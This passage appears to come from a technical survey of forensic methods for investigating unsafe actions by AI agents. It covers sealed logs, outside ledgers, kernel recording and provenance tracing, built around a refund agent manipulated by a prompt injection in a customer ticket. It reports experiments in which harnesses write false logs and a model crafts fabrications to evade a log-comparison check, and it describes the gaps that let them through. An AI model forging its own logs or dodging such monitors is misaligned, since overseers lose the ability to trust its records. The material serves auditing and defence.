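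A language model did the auditing and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People checked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The frameworks are mostly coding agents with public source code, so the audit provides little evidence about commercial customer-service platforms. Still, two models with access to the code found no examples, which is reasonably good evidence that such records are at least rare among these frameworks.

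Next, the team added a hash chain to aider and made it write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28, as expected, because it sealed whatever aider wrote. The experiment is a useful demonstration that a real harness can produce a false log that passes verification.

SWE-agent lost information without any interference. It accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same with calls with an invalid argument. With GPT-5.5 as the model, this happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the logs looked complete.

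Since SWE-agent refused these calls, its log probably isn't missing any action that took effect. But an investigator wouldn't see what the model tried to do, or the refusal that the model read before its next decision. If a refund agent had this flaw, an attempt to pay two refunds at once could disappear from the log, leaving only the one payment that followed. Of the 365 unaltered logs that the team compared with its outside account, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

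### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can tell that a log has been altered, using 115 logs from the first set of runs. They copied each log and made one change to the copy, by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one for an event that never happened. Three language models read the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions and judged whether each had been altered. Twenty people did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

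| Reader | Flagged among altered logs | Flagged among clean logs | Entry removed | Entry rewritten | Entry added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

The last three columns give the share of each kind of alteration that the reader flagged. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall but missed half of the altered logs. Gemini caught more because it flagged more logs in general, including two in five clean ones. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the logs with a missing entry and 20% of the clean ones, so it could hardly detect omissions.

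Even Claude's 5% false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. Half of the logs in the experiment were altered. If only one in a hundred were, about eleven of every twelve logs that Claude flagged would be false alarms.

The team made the alterations subtle by revising its method over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. A skilled attacker might make alterations that are even harder to detect, because some of the team's rewrites changed a test's verdict but left the error messages around it in place.

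The results were similar for the 28 false aider logs. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Claude objected to 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest logs. It objected to all 14 that had an added sentence reporting a test run, where the log contained no test output. When the team asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the added sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A model asked to summarise a log may therefore repeat a fabrication as a finding, even if it would have doubted it when asked whether the log was faithful.

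The models also judged their own evidence poorly. For every answer, they had to quote passages from the material and label each one as corroborated or uncorroborated. A corroborated passage rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then traced each passage to its author.

| Reader | Corroborated, by its own account | Corroborated, by the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
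| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 41% | 55 points |

The rule was lenient because it counted tool results as corroboration even though the harness had filed them. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness hadn't written. Human annotators agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 sampled quotations, and when they disagreed with it about who had written a passage, they were usually stricter. The gap also appeared in new data. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the team predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and Claude overrated it by 30.

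In the refund case, a model-written report might cite the agent's plan at e4, the check's verdict at e5 and the confirmation email at e8 as three pieces of evidence that agree. The agent wrote both the plan and the email, and the verdict is the harness's account of what the check returned. The same process logged all three, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Given the log, the failing test's output and the final code changes, the three models still correctly named the fault in 74 to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when given the final code alone. But "fault" here means the software bug the agent had to deal with, not the component that caused an unsafe action. The tasks were all programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the false-writing test used a single-turn harness. The human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, not forensic investigators.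 Longer logs might give readers more inconsistencies to find, but might also make them easier to miss. The exact percentages may not apply to a customer-service agent, but nothing in the study suggests that careful reading can replace a second source.

### What seals are still good for

A seal is most useful against someone who wants to change the log later. The employee who typed 500 may not realise that the limit matters until the customer has the money. If an outside service holds h_8 by then, the log will no longer match it if someone changes e5 to read 50. To avoid the mismatch, someone would have to falsify the entry as the harness writes it, before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Compromised code could do this, but the employee is much less likely to.

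An early anchor also preserves evidence from before an attack. If a malicious skill took over the harness on Tuesday, the investigator can still trust that Monday's anchored entries are unchanged, including any that show how the skill arrived. Monday's log may be incomplete, however, because an ordinary bug could have caused the harness to omit events.

Personal data can be deleted from a sealed log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which keeps its log on a separate machine from the agent, computes its chain from digests of the content rather than from the encrypted text, so the company can erase a customer's message and still verify the rest of the log. A log on a separate machine still needs an anchor, because an administrator there could rewrite the entire table.

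Sealing an event in Agent Flight Recorder typically took about 48 microseconds, and anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network. Many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They think a public blockchain is justified when the organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party.

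A report on the incident should present the result of verifying the seal separately from its interpretation of the log. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a tool for examining messages between agents, validates a trace's integrity separately from interpreting its contents. In the refund case, if the seal were valid and promptly anchored, the investigator could write that the entry for e5 has listed the limit as 500 euros since the time of the anchor. To write that the check applied that limit, the investigator would need evidence that didn't come from the harness, such as the check's own configuration history.

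## Recording from outside the agent process

Compromised harness code can write anything in its own log, but to pay the refund it still has to send the ticket to the model and a payment request to the refund tool. Both messages leave the harness process, so a separate program that the harness doesn't control can copy them in transit. The copies form an outside ledger, which an investigator can compare with the harness's log instead of judging the log by how plausible it looks.

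### Four places to record

A company can record an agent's messages with proxies, which are programs that pass messages between two other programs and can keep copies of them. It can put one proxy between the harness and the model, and another between the harness and its tools. It can also record activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because every program has to go through it to start a process, open a file or use the network. The company that serves the model may also keep its own copy of each call.

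| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | What the investigator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on model traffic | Every request and reply, including the exact context at e4 | What the harness did with a reply; any tool result that never went back to the model | The proxy and whoever runs it; that the harness had no other route to the model |
| Proxy on tool calls | The refund call at e6 and the tool's response at e7 | Actions by another route, such as a script that contacts the payment service directly | The proxy; the tool's account of what it did |
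| Kernel | Processes, files and connections, including ones the harness never logged | Text inside encrypted connections; why the model acted | The kernel and everyone with administrator rights |
| Model provider's copy | The requests and replies the provider stored | Everything except model calls | The provider, whose model is a suspect |

Any of these could miss the 500-euro limit. If the refund check runs inside the harness, the limit never leaves the process. If the check is a separate service, a proxy in front of it would record the amount and the verdict, but the limit only if the service returned it.

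The investigator also needs to know which program wrote the ledger. *Airlock* (2026), a design for confining agents, runs its ledger program in a virtual machine that can prove what software it contains. The program sends its records to a remote ledger, so they survive even if someone later takes over the machine. Its network records contain only metadata, such as when a connection opened. In the refund case, they would show a connection to the payment service, but not the 480 euros.

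How much a company has to record depends on what it wants to prove. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), one authenticated action and a complete list of permissions can be enough to show that an agent broke a rule. Showing that the agent never broke a rule takes independent records that would have captured any violation. The payment provider's statement could prove that the 480-euro refund went out. To prove that the agent made no other refund above 50 euros, the company would need records of every route the agent could have used to pay one.

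### Comparing the ledger with the log

Dai and colleagues built a ledger that records both sides of the harness. One part logs every message between the harness and the model, and the other logs every process started and every file changed. A program then splits the harness's log into units, each of which is one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool result. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R is the set in the harness's log, the program looks for two differences:

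L \ R: in the ledger but not in the log, so the harness omitted it

R \ L: in the log but not in the ledger, so the harness fabricated or rewrote it

The program matches text mechanically, without a reader's judgement. Each log format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, plus a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. The rest of the system is about 230 lines.

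Suppose the refund company's harness has falsified three entries:

| Event | Harness's log | Outside ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | The plan, with the added sentence "A manager has approved this refund" | The plan without that sentence | Fabrication |
| e6 | A refund call for 48 euros | A refund call for 480 euros | Rewrite |
| e8 | No entry | A call that sends the confirmation email | Omission |

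Comparing the log with the ledger reveals the rewrite, because the 48-euro call appears only in the log and the 480-euro call appears only in the ledger.

The false log from the previous section, which omits the injected sentence from the ticket, is harder to detect. The ledger would contain the request to the model with the full ticket, so anyone who compared it with the log would see the difference. Dai and colleagues' program would report the omission if the agent had fetched the ticket with a tool, because the ticket would then count as a tool result. But the program doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, so it wouldn't report the omission if the harness had put the ticket in the prompt. A company whose customers write part of the prompt should extend the comparison to cover the prompt.

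An entry in the harness's log can be true even if it has no counterpart in the outside recordings. If a manager really had approved the refund by clicking a button on an internal web page, the click might not have passed through either recorder. The company would need to record that page too, or the program would treat a real approval like an invented one.

### Testing the comparison

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly difficult conditions. The table's last column counts clean logs that the program wrongly flagged as containing a fabrication or rewrite.

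| Test | Falsified logs detected | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing false logs as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered logs from the DeepSeek V4 runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Altered logs from the GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Same rules and model, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Fabrications by a model that knew the rules | 65 of 100 | Not applicable |

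All 28 false aider logs had passed their own hash-chain checks, but the comparison detected every one. The researchers knew in advance what was false, so the result shows only that the mechanism works.

A real investigator has one unfamiliar log and no clean copy to compare it with. To simulate this, the team altered one unit in each of 115 logs from the DeepSeek runs and gave the program one log at a time. The program detected 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. Three of the missed fabrications were copies of text that the ledger already contained, and the other two were in parts of the log that no rule covered.

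The false alarm rate in that test is hard to interpret. With only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. Most of these alarms occurred because a harness may log the last tool result of a run without sending it back to the model, so the ledger has no copy. The team had foreseen this for one log format and extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs, which left one false alarm. The extension makes sense, but because the team chose it after seeing the data, the final count is probably too low.

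For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team therefore fixed every rule and exemption before any log existed. The program detected all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no fabrication alarm on the 84 clean logs. It reported omissions in 15 of the clean logs, all of them SWE-agent logs that did lack tool calls. With no false alarms in 84 logs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, and the logs cover only 14 different tasks. The program flagged all 199 clean logs that the team compared with the ledger of a different run, so the rules weren't simply too lax to flag anything.

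The missed rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool result, which the exemption leaves unchecked. If the refund harness stopped as soon as the email tool responded, its log could record a bounced confirmation email as delivered, and the comparison would not detect it.

The team later ran cline and opencode under the same rules. Five of the 52 detections in those runs depend on a correction the team made to its scoring after the original script failed to read opencode's logs properly.

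In the hardest test, DeepSeek V4 Pro received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and tried to add one undetectable fabrication to each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded. The program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times it appeared there.

The team then changed the program to let each piece of text in the ledger account for only one log entry, except for repeated tool results, which some harnesses legitimately store twice. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline logs that the original had passed. In the refund case, if the check returned its verdict as a tool result, the exception might still let a harness log one genuine approval twice and make a second refund look approved.

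### A harness that also lies to the model

A proxy on model traffic records what the harness sent to the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues tested this on 14 runs with a harness that changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false result as the log.

The falsification showed up in the other part of the ledger, which records exit codes. When a process ends, it leaves an exit code with the operating system, usually zero for success and another number for failure. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failed result to falsify, and in all 11 the recorded exit code contradicted the log. The same check flagged none of 14 runs whose logs had not been falsified.

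In the refund case, the harness could send the model a false verdict, showing the refund as allowed when the check had refused it. The log and the model traffic would both contain the false verdict, and only a recorder at the check itself would show the refusal.

Giving a reader the ledger may make this kind of lie more convincing. The model failed to fix the software bug in two of the 14 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged both bugs unfixed when it had only the log, but judged both fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. In the much larger set of ordinary Claude runs, adding the ledger changed the share of faults that readers named correctly by at most two percentage points. The benefit came from comparing the two accounts mechanically, and an investigator shouldn't expect it from giving a language model more material.

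### Protecting the ledger from the harness and the operator

The comparison is unreliable if the harness can write to the ledger or bypass the proxy. In Dai and colleagues' first runs, the harness had the ledger's database address and could have inserted entries under the outside recorder's name, although it never did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team gave each recorder its own database account and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy. The harness made no outside connection in any of the 84 runs.

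Confinement can also change an agent's behavior. When the team first tried it with aider, the harness could no longer download information about its model and used a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after one model call, and the team had to repeat the test with the correct limit. A company should compare confined and unconfined runs before treating the ledger as a record of normal operation.

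Tampering by the operator is harder to rule out. The refund company runs the proxy and owns the database, so it could rewrite the ledger to match a false log, but it can't change the model provider's copies of the model calls. The team retrieved those copies for all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs within 24 hours, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. Running the comparison on the provider's copies gave the same findings.

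The provider returned only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode, but every returned copy matched. This evidence comes from one provider, so a company that wants to rely on such copies should find out what its own provider stores and for how long. Provider copies would help with the ticket at e1 and the plan at e4, but not with the payment at e7, for which the payment provider's statement is the better outside source.

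The overhead is modest. In principle, the ledger needs 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checks, enough for one full copy plus 8% for everything else. In practice, it took 2.78 times the storage of the logs, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step and the recorder kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

### What kernel records show

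Kernel records are most useful when an agent can run its own programs. If the model writes a script that copies a password file to an outside server, the harness may log only that a script ran, while the kernel can record that the script opened the file and connected to the server.

But a kernel record doesn't show how the model interpreted the text. In the refund case, the injected sentence reaches the model inside an encrypted request, which the kernel handles as a block of data sent by one process. Kernel records can show that the harness then contacted the payment service, but not which sentence led the model to request this. Sardianos and colleagues call this a mismatch of abstraction, which recording more system events can't fix.

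*AgentSight* (2025) is designed to link a model's replies to system events. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record system events and read model traffic before encryption and after decryption. It links a reply to an event if the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants, the times are close, and the details match. For example, if a reply asks to delete a file and a process started by the agent deletes it a second later, the tool would link the two. A language model then interprets the combined record.

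These links can break if the action happens later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has exited. The process that runs it doesn't descend from the agent, and too much time has passed for *AgentSight* to match it to the model's reply.

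Bao and colleagues' tool gives each new model prompt an identifier and attaches it to every file the agent then writes. When the scheduler opens the script, the scheduler's process picks up the identifier, which links it to the prompt. In a second case, the tool traced a harmful command to an instruction that an earlier session had written into a file. The identifier points to a whole prompt, so an investigator would still have to work out which part of it influenced the model.

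The tool slowed three test tasks by 4.5 to 8.0%, compared with 1.7 to 4.5% for *AgentSight*. Bao and colleagues tested the tool's tracing on only those two cases and didn't measure how often it links the wrong events or misses a link.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track files and processes in a similar way but don't try to recover what the model read. Their tool slowed its test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5%. When a process started by the agent ends, the tool marks its parent as influenced, even if no data passed between them. This avoids losing track of short-lived processes, but some of the resulting links are only possible influences. The tool also relies on the attacker not controlling the kernel.

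### Does kernel evidence help detect attacks?

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, covering 17 kinds of threat. To measure how much kernel records add, they tested how well ten detectors distinguished malicious sessions from harmless ones using the application's records (the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript), the kernel's records, or both.

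The scores are AUROC values, where AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On attack families that weren't in the training data, XGBoost, a standard method, scored 0.750 with kernel records and 0.850 with both sources. The best detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.922 with kernel records alone. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both sources.

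The average scores for particular attacks show why the two sources complement each other. These scores come from an easier test, in which the detectors had trained on examples of the same attacks.

| Attack | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Injection through retrieved references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
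| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The copied credentials never appeared in the agent's transcript, so the application records gave little sign of the theft. The injection through retrieved references worked entirely through text and left no distinctive pattern of system events. The refund attack resembles the injection more than the theft, because the agent used an ordinary tool in the usual way.

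The study probably makes kernel evidence look somewhat better than it is. A session counted as malicious only if the attack's effect matched a signature in the recorded evidence, and some of those signatures were patterns of system events. The detectors used general counts rather than the signatures, but the labels were still biased towards attacks that leave visible traces. When the team also counted sessions where the malicious material was present but never used, scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18.

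Some detectors had also learned details of the agent software. On 592 sessions with a different model and harness, XGBoost scored 0.842 using both sources, but another detector, TabPFN, dropped to 0.662. TabPFN had relied on a count of temporary files that Claude Code always creates and the new harness often doesn't.

The sensor ran in the same container as the agent, and the researchers acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it. They also measured whether a session was malicious, not which component caused the harm. The study gives good reason to keep kernel records for agents that can run programs, but it doesn't show that those records can identify the cause of an unsafe action.

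### Numbered channels and a log that comes before the action

The ledger of Dai and colleagues works alongside existing harnesses, but a company designing a new system could build in outside recording from the start. Sardianos and colleagues propose HANSARD, an architecture with recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegation. Each recorder keeps its signing key in protected hardware and numbers the entries on each channel in order.

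In the refund run, the tool channel would contain entry 1 for the order lookup, entry 2 for the refund and entry 3 for the email. If somebody later deleted the refund entry, the numbers would jump from 1 to 3. A hash chain also detects a deleted entry, but the numbers matter most when an entry never reaches the store. The recorder has already used number 2, so the system can detect the gap as soon as entry 3 arrives and raise an alarm during the run.

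The scheme has three gaps. Like a hash chain, it can miss the removal of the last entry, here the email at e8. It doesn't number actions that never pass a recorder. And a compromised recorder could skip an event before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent such omissions within a single organisation, and rely on comparing records across organisations to expose them. Their five recording points don't include a check's decision, so the refund company would have to run its check as a tool or add a sixth point. The HANSARD proposal includes no measurements of accuracy or overhead.

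Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, go further by making the log part of how the agent works. Nothing runs until the log contains the intended action and a decision to allow it. Four kinds of component share the log, and each can write only certain types of entry. For the refund, they would work like this:

1. The driver calls the model and logs its intention to refund 480 euros.
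2. A voter, in this case the refund check, reads the intention and logs a vote.
3. The decider reads the vote and logs a decision to go ahead or stop.
4. The executor reads the decision, pays the refund and logs the result.

Only administrators can change the voters' policy, and they do so through the same log. If the refund limit were part of that policy, the log would show when it became 500 euros, whereas any of the outside recorders could miss that change.

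The executor is the riskiest component because it may run code that the model wrote. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider the case where such code makes the executor misreport everything it does afterwards. The executor can't write votes or decisions, so the log would still show which actions it had permission to take. An investigator could find the false results by comparing those permitted actions with the payment provider's statement.

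This protection depends on keeping the driver, which logs the model's output, separate from the executor. In the experiments, the two ran alongside each other, so code that took over the executor might also have reached the driver. Only one of the three versions the team built can separate them.

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured their system's overhead and how well it blocked attacks. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, most of it the agent's standing instructions. On AgentDojo, a rule-based voter cut the success rate of attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%, although the team had derived the rules from the same model's runs on that benchmark. The rules also blocked some legitimate work. Adding a second voter based on a language model restored most of that work, but tasks took 82% longer than with no defence. The team didn't test whether an investigator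 could detect false entries in the log, as Dai and colleagues did for their ledger.

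## Rebuilding the chain of events behind the action

Once the record of a run agrees with an outside source, the investigator works out which events led to the unsafe action. The refund run has only eight events, but a long agent run can have thousands, most of them unrelated to the harm. Backward tracing starts at the harmful effect and follows recorded links back to what came before it. This produces a provenance graph, whose nodes are events or pieces of data and whose edges show which ones fed or triggered others.

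### Backward tracing in operating systems

The method comes from investigations of break-ins on ordinary computers. King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* describes BackTracker, a 2003 tool that starts from a detection point, such as a suspicious file, and finds the files and processes that could have affected it.

While the computer runs, BackTracker records when one process starts another and when a process reads or writes a file. After a break-in, it reads this record backward. Suppose file X had the wrong contents at time 10, and process C had written to it at time 6. BackTracker adds C to a graph of possible causes, then looks for events that affected C before time 6. If C read a file at time 5, BackTracker adds that file too. It leaves out anything C read at time 7, which was too late to affect X.

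In one attack on a computer they had set up as bait, the researchers noticed a strange program running. The graph led back from the program to its download, and from there to a command shell that the web server had started, which showed how the attacker got in. Recording slowed the computer by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of log per day under a heavy workload.

BackTracker's graph contains everything that could have affected the detection point, which may be far more than what actually affected it. The problem is worst for a program that runs for days and reads thousands of files, because anything it writes may depend on everything it has read so far. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) notes that later tools split long-running processes into smaller units, so each output has fewer possible sources.

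### Why it overreaches for agents

Splitting the run into smaller units doesn't help much with a language model, because the model receives its whole context again at every decision. Any text in that context may have influenced the action, and an ordinary log doesn't show which text did. In the refund run, the trace leads from the payment at e7 to the call at e6. By then the context held the company's rules, the ticket, the order details, the plan and the check's approval, so the trace keeps e1 to e5 and removes only e8. If the context had also contained 300 other tool results, the trace would have kept all of those too.

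Summaries can make this worse. Shah and Kathrotia consider a harness that merges many turns into one summary and gives the summary the lowest trust label among those turns. If one turn contains an untrusted web page, the harness labels the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, recording a source for each claim, or keeping untrusted tool outputs in variables that the model refers to by name.

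### How AgentTriage builds the chain

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, avoid this overreach by accepting only links that the running system recorded explicitly. Their program takes a trace and a policy that someone fixed before the run, and it doesn't use a language model. Anyone with the same inputs and the same version of the program can recompute the diagnosis and get the same result. It works in six steps:

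1. Translate the events. Agent frameworks use different log formats, so an adapter for each one maps its events to 13 shared types. These are incoming text, the model's plans, tool calls, tool results, memory reads, memory writes, changes to arguments, attempts at a security-relevant effect, the results of those attempts, decisions by checks, decisions by people, verification results and safe responses.
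2. Join calls to results. A call shows only that the agent attempted something. The program treats the action as executed only if a result with the same call identifier confirms it.
3. Build the provenance graph. Each attempt at a security-relevant effect becomes two nodes, one for the values in the call and one for the effect. An investigator can then ask where an amount came from separately from whether the payment went through.
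4. Cut the slice. The program selects the latest completed effect, follows the accepted links backwards, and discards everything else, including parallel branches and later events.
5. Apply the policy. The program works out whether the action was allowed, and whether it was blocked, attempted or executed. For a forbidden action that was attempted or executed, it goes through six kinds of safeguard in a fixed order and names the first two that the events show to have failed.
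6. Attach the evidence. Each claim in the diagnosis lists the identifiers of the events that support it. If the required events are missing, the program reports an insufficient trace instead of guessing.

### Which links count

The adapters collect their information through hooks, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points in the framework and record what passes. AgentTriage accepts three kinds of link from them:

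- A declared parent, which the framework or hook has to name explicitly.
- A call identifier shared by a request and its result.
- Declared field lineage, where a hook records that a value from one event went into a named argument of another.

Time order alone isn't enough to rebuild the chain of events, because an agent can run several tools at once. A result from one branch may arrive just before an action in another branch without affecting it. When an event has no declared parent, the adapter for Agent Zero, one of the five frameworks in the study, uses the previous event as the parent, so some of the adapter's parent links may reflect only time order.

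Similar wording isn't enough to verify a link either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent received an untrusted request to write a particular marker to a particular file, then called its file-writing tool with exactly that marker and path. No hook had recorded the values moving from the request to the call, so AgentTriage left the field link unverified.

Even an obvious match calls for this caution, because text matching has produced both missed detections and false alarms. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, built a gate that compares the contents of tool calls with text the agent has read, to stop protected data from leaving the system. Rewriting a parameter was enough to evade the comparison. The gate also denied actions in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because agents often have good reason to reuse what they have read.

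### The links in the refund case

The policy for the refund case has to be the company's rule that the agent may not refund more than 50 euros. If someone copied the limit from the refund check's settings instead, a 480-euro refund would count as authorised.

| Link | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund call (e6) to payment (e7) | Same call identifier | Established |
| Lookup request (e2) to order details (e3) | Same call identifier | Established |
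| Order details (e3) to the amount in the refund call (e6) | The harness recorded copying the order total | Established, if the record exists |
| Approval (e5) to refund call (e6) | The call names the approval as its parent | Established as a trigger |
| Ticket (e1) to plan (e4) | The ticket was in the context, and the plan matches its instruction | Influence unproven |
| Payment (e7) to email (e8) | The email came after the payment | Dropped from the slice |

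Whether the log shows that the refund amount came from the order details depends on how the harness builds the call. If the model writes "order total" in the refund call, and the harness replaces it with 480 from the lookup result and logs the substitution, the log shows where the amount came from. If the model wrote 480 itself, the matching numbers would be only weak evidence that it came from the lookup, because the customer may also have mentioned the price in the ticket.

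The trace omits the email at e8 because nothing leads from it back to the payment. But AgentTriage selects the payment only because the refund log has no result for the email, which makes the payment the latest completed effect. If the harness had also logged the email's delivery, AgentTriage would select and diagnose the email instead. An investigator who already knows which actions were unsafe should run a separate trace starting from each one.

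The ticket's effect is harder to establish. The parent links from e1 to e4 show that the ticket started the chain of events in which the model made its plan, but not that the injected sentence changed the plan. A hook can record a program copying a number from one field to another, but it can't record the sentence's influence on the decision to give a full refund in the same way. The model might instead have misapplied the company's rules to an ordinary complaint. The investigator has to rerun the decision without the sentence to find out, so the link is unproven at this stage.

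AgentTriage could still recommend safeguards to repair. It would probably list the check on the agent's actions first, which fits the wrong limit at e5. But the program goes through safeguards in a fixed order and doesn't measure their effect, so this wouldn't show that the check contributed more to the refund than the ticket did.

The program would also name input screening if the adapter labeled the ticket a direct request, because the chain of parent links is sufficient evidence in that case. If the adapter labeled the ticket outside content, like a web page, the program would require declared field lineage from the ticket to a dangerous argument. The refund log has no such record, so the program would not name input screening.

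### How accurate the diagnoses are

Ying and colleagues first tested whether one format could represent runs from five frameworks: TaskWeaver, Agent Zero, LangGraph, Goose and Microsoft Agent Framework. They used ten attack scenarios and two harmless ones, and ran each three times on every framework that supported it. All 159 runs produced a complete record. Three of the frameworks supply their own call identifiers. The adapter has to create them for TaskWeaver and Agent Zero, so matching a call to its result in those two depends on the adapter working correctly.

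The team then measured accuracy on 120 separate cases. Two people labelled each case from the recorded evidence without seeing the program's answer, and a third resolved their disagreements. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it correctly identified the effect, its status and arguments, the policy outcome and the supporting evidence.

AgentTriage met this standard in 103 of 120 cases (85.8%). The best alternative, a language model that received the same events and had to answer in the same format, met it in 68.3%. The difference is 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 25.8), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Only 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims lacked the necessary support. Its worst result was 79.2%, on TaskWeaver. When the team removed one step at a time, removing the slice lowered the score most, and removing the final evidence check raised the share of unsupported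 claims by 8.6 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that AgentTriage reads traces consistently, but weaker evidence that it finds the cause of an unsafe action. The agents attempted or carried out a forbidden action in only 30 of the 120 cases, and on those AgentTriage scored 0.833 at naming the failed safeguard, with a wide interval of 0.690 to 0.927. The human labels also came from the same recorded events and followed a codebook with the same categories, so neither the people nor the program could account for an event that the hooks had missed. The paper acknowledges that a reproducible diagnosis may still be wrong.

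AgentTriage also assumes the hooks report events accurately and an attacker can't change the stored evidence. It would build a valid graph around a harmless complaint if given the false refund log, which lacked the injected sentence. The investigator can avoid this by building the graph from the outside ledger where that ledger has the necessary events.

### Tracing an incident into the application's code

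A trace may show that harmful text came from a knowledge base but not which part of the program loaded it. Origin, a tool by Cai, Kim and Liu, looks for the compromise entry point, which is the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application.

The main example is GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports from web pages and stored documents. A user complains that one report contains false information. The analyst uses the log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation is a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the source code has 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data, and the analyst can rule out only 377 of them from the log. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would take hours.

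Origin analyses the source code to work out how data can move between variables. It also sorts functions into groups, such as those that recall stored information, those that assemble prompts, and those that plan and act. Developers have to label some functions to make this possible, between 2.4% and 8.9% of the functions in the five applications tested. For the false report, the analyst's first query is:

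CHECK (PK DEPENDS_ON RR) AND (PA DEPENDS_ON PK)

RR stands for the functions that recall stored information, PK for those that assemble prompts, and PA for those that plan and act. The query checks whether stored data can reach a prompt and whether data from a prompt can reach an action, which reduces the graph from 7,284 variables to 2,213. The analyst inspects the relevant functions, then runs a second query between two specific variables, which leads to the call that loads documents. If the application logged that call's arguments, the analyst can tell the user which file to delete; otherwise, the developers know where to add logging.

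Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications, and it led to the correct entry point in all eight. Five attacks took two queries each, and the other three, which had two phases, took four each. They also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct start and end points and asked them to recover the path between them. Only one of the 24 attempts succeeded.

The tool's developers conducted the eight successful case studies themselves, and they added one of its nine sorting rules after a case study revealed a gap. An analyst who doesn't know the tool might do worse. Origin shows where the code allows data to flow, so the analyst still needs the log to tell which of those paths the attack used.

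Origin's biggest limitation is that it is intended for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. The refund agent is outside that scope because the model chooses the next tool. Origin did work on SWE-agent, where the model also chooses its tools in a loop, but only because the malicious text entered before the loop and the harmful effect came after it.

### Causes planted in an earlier session

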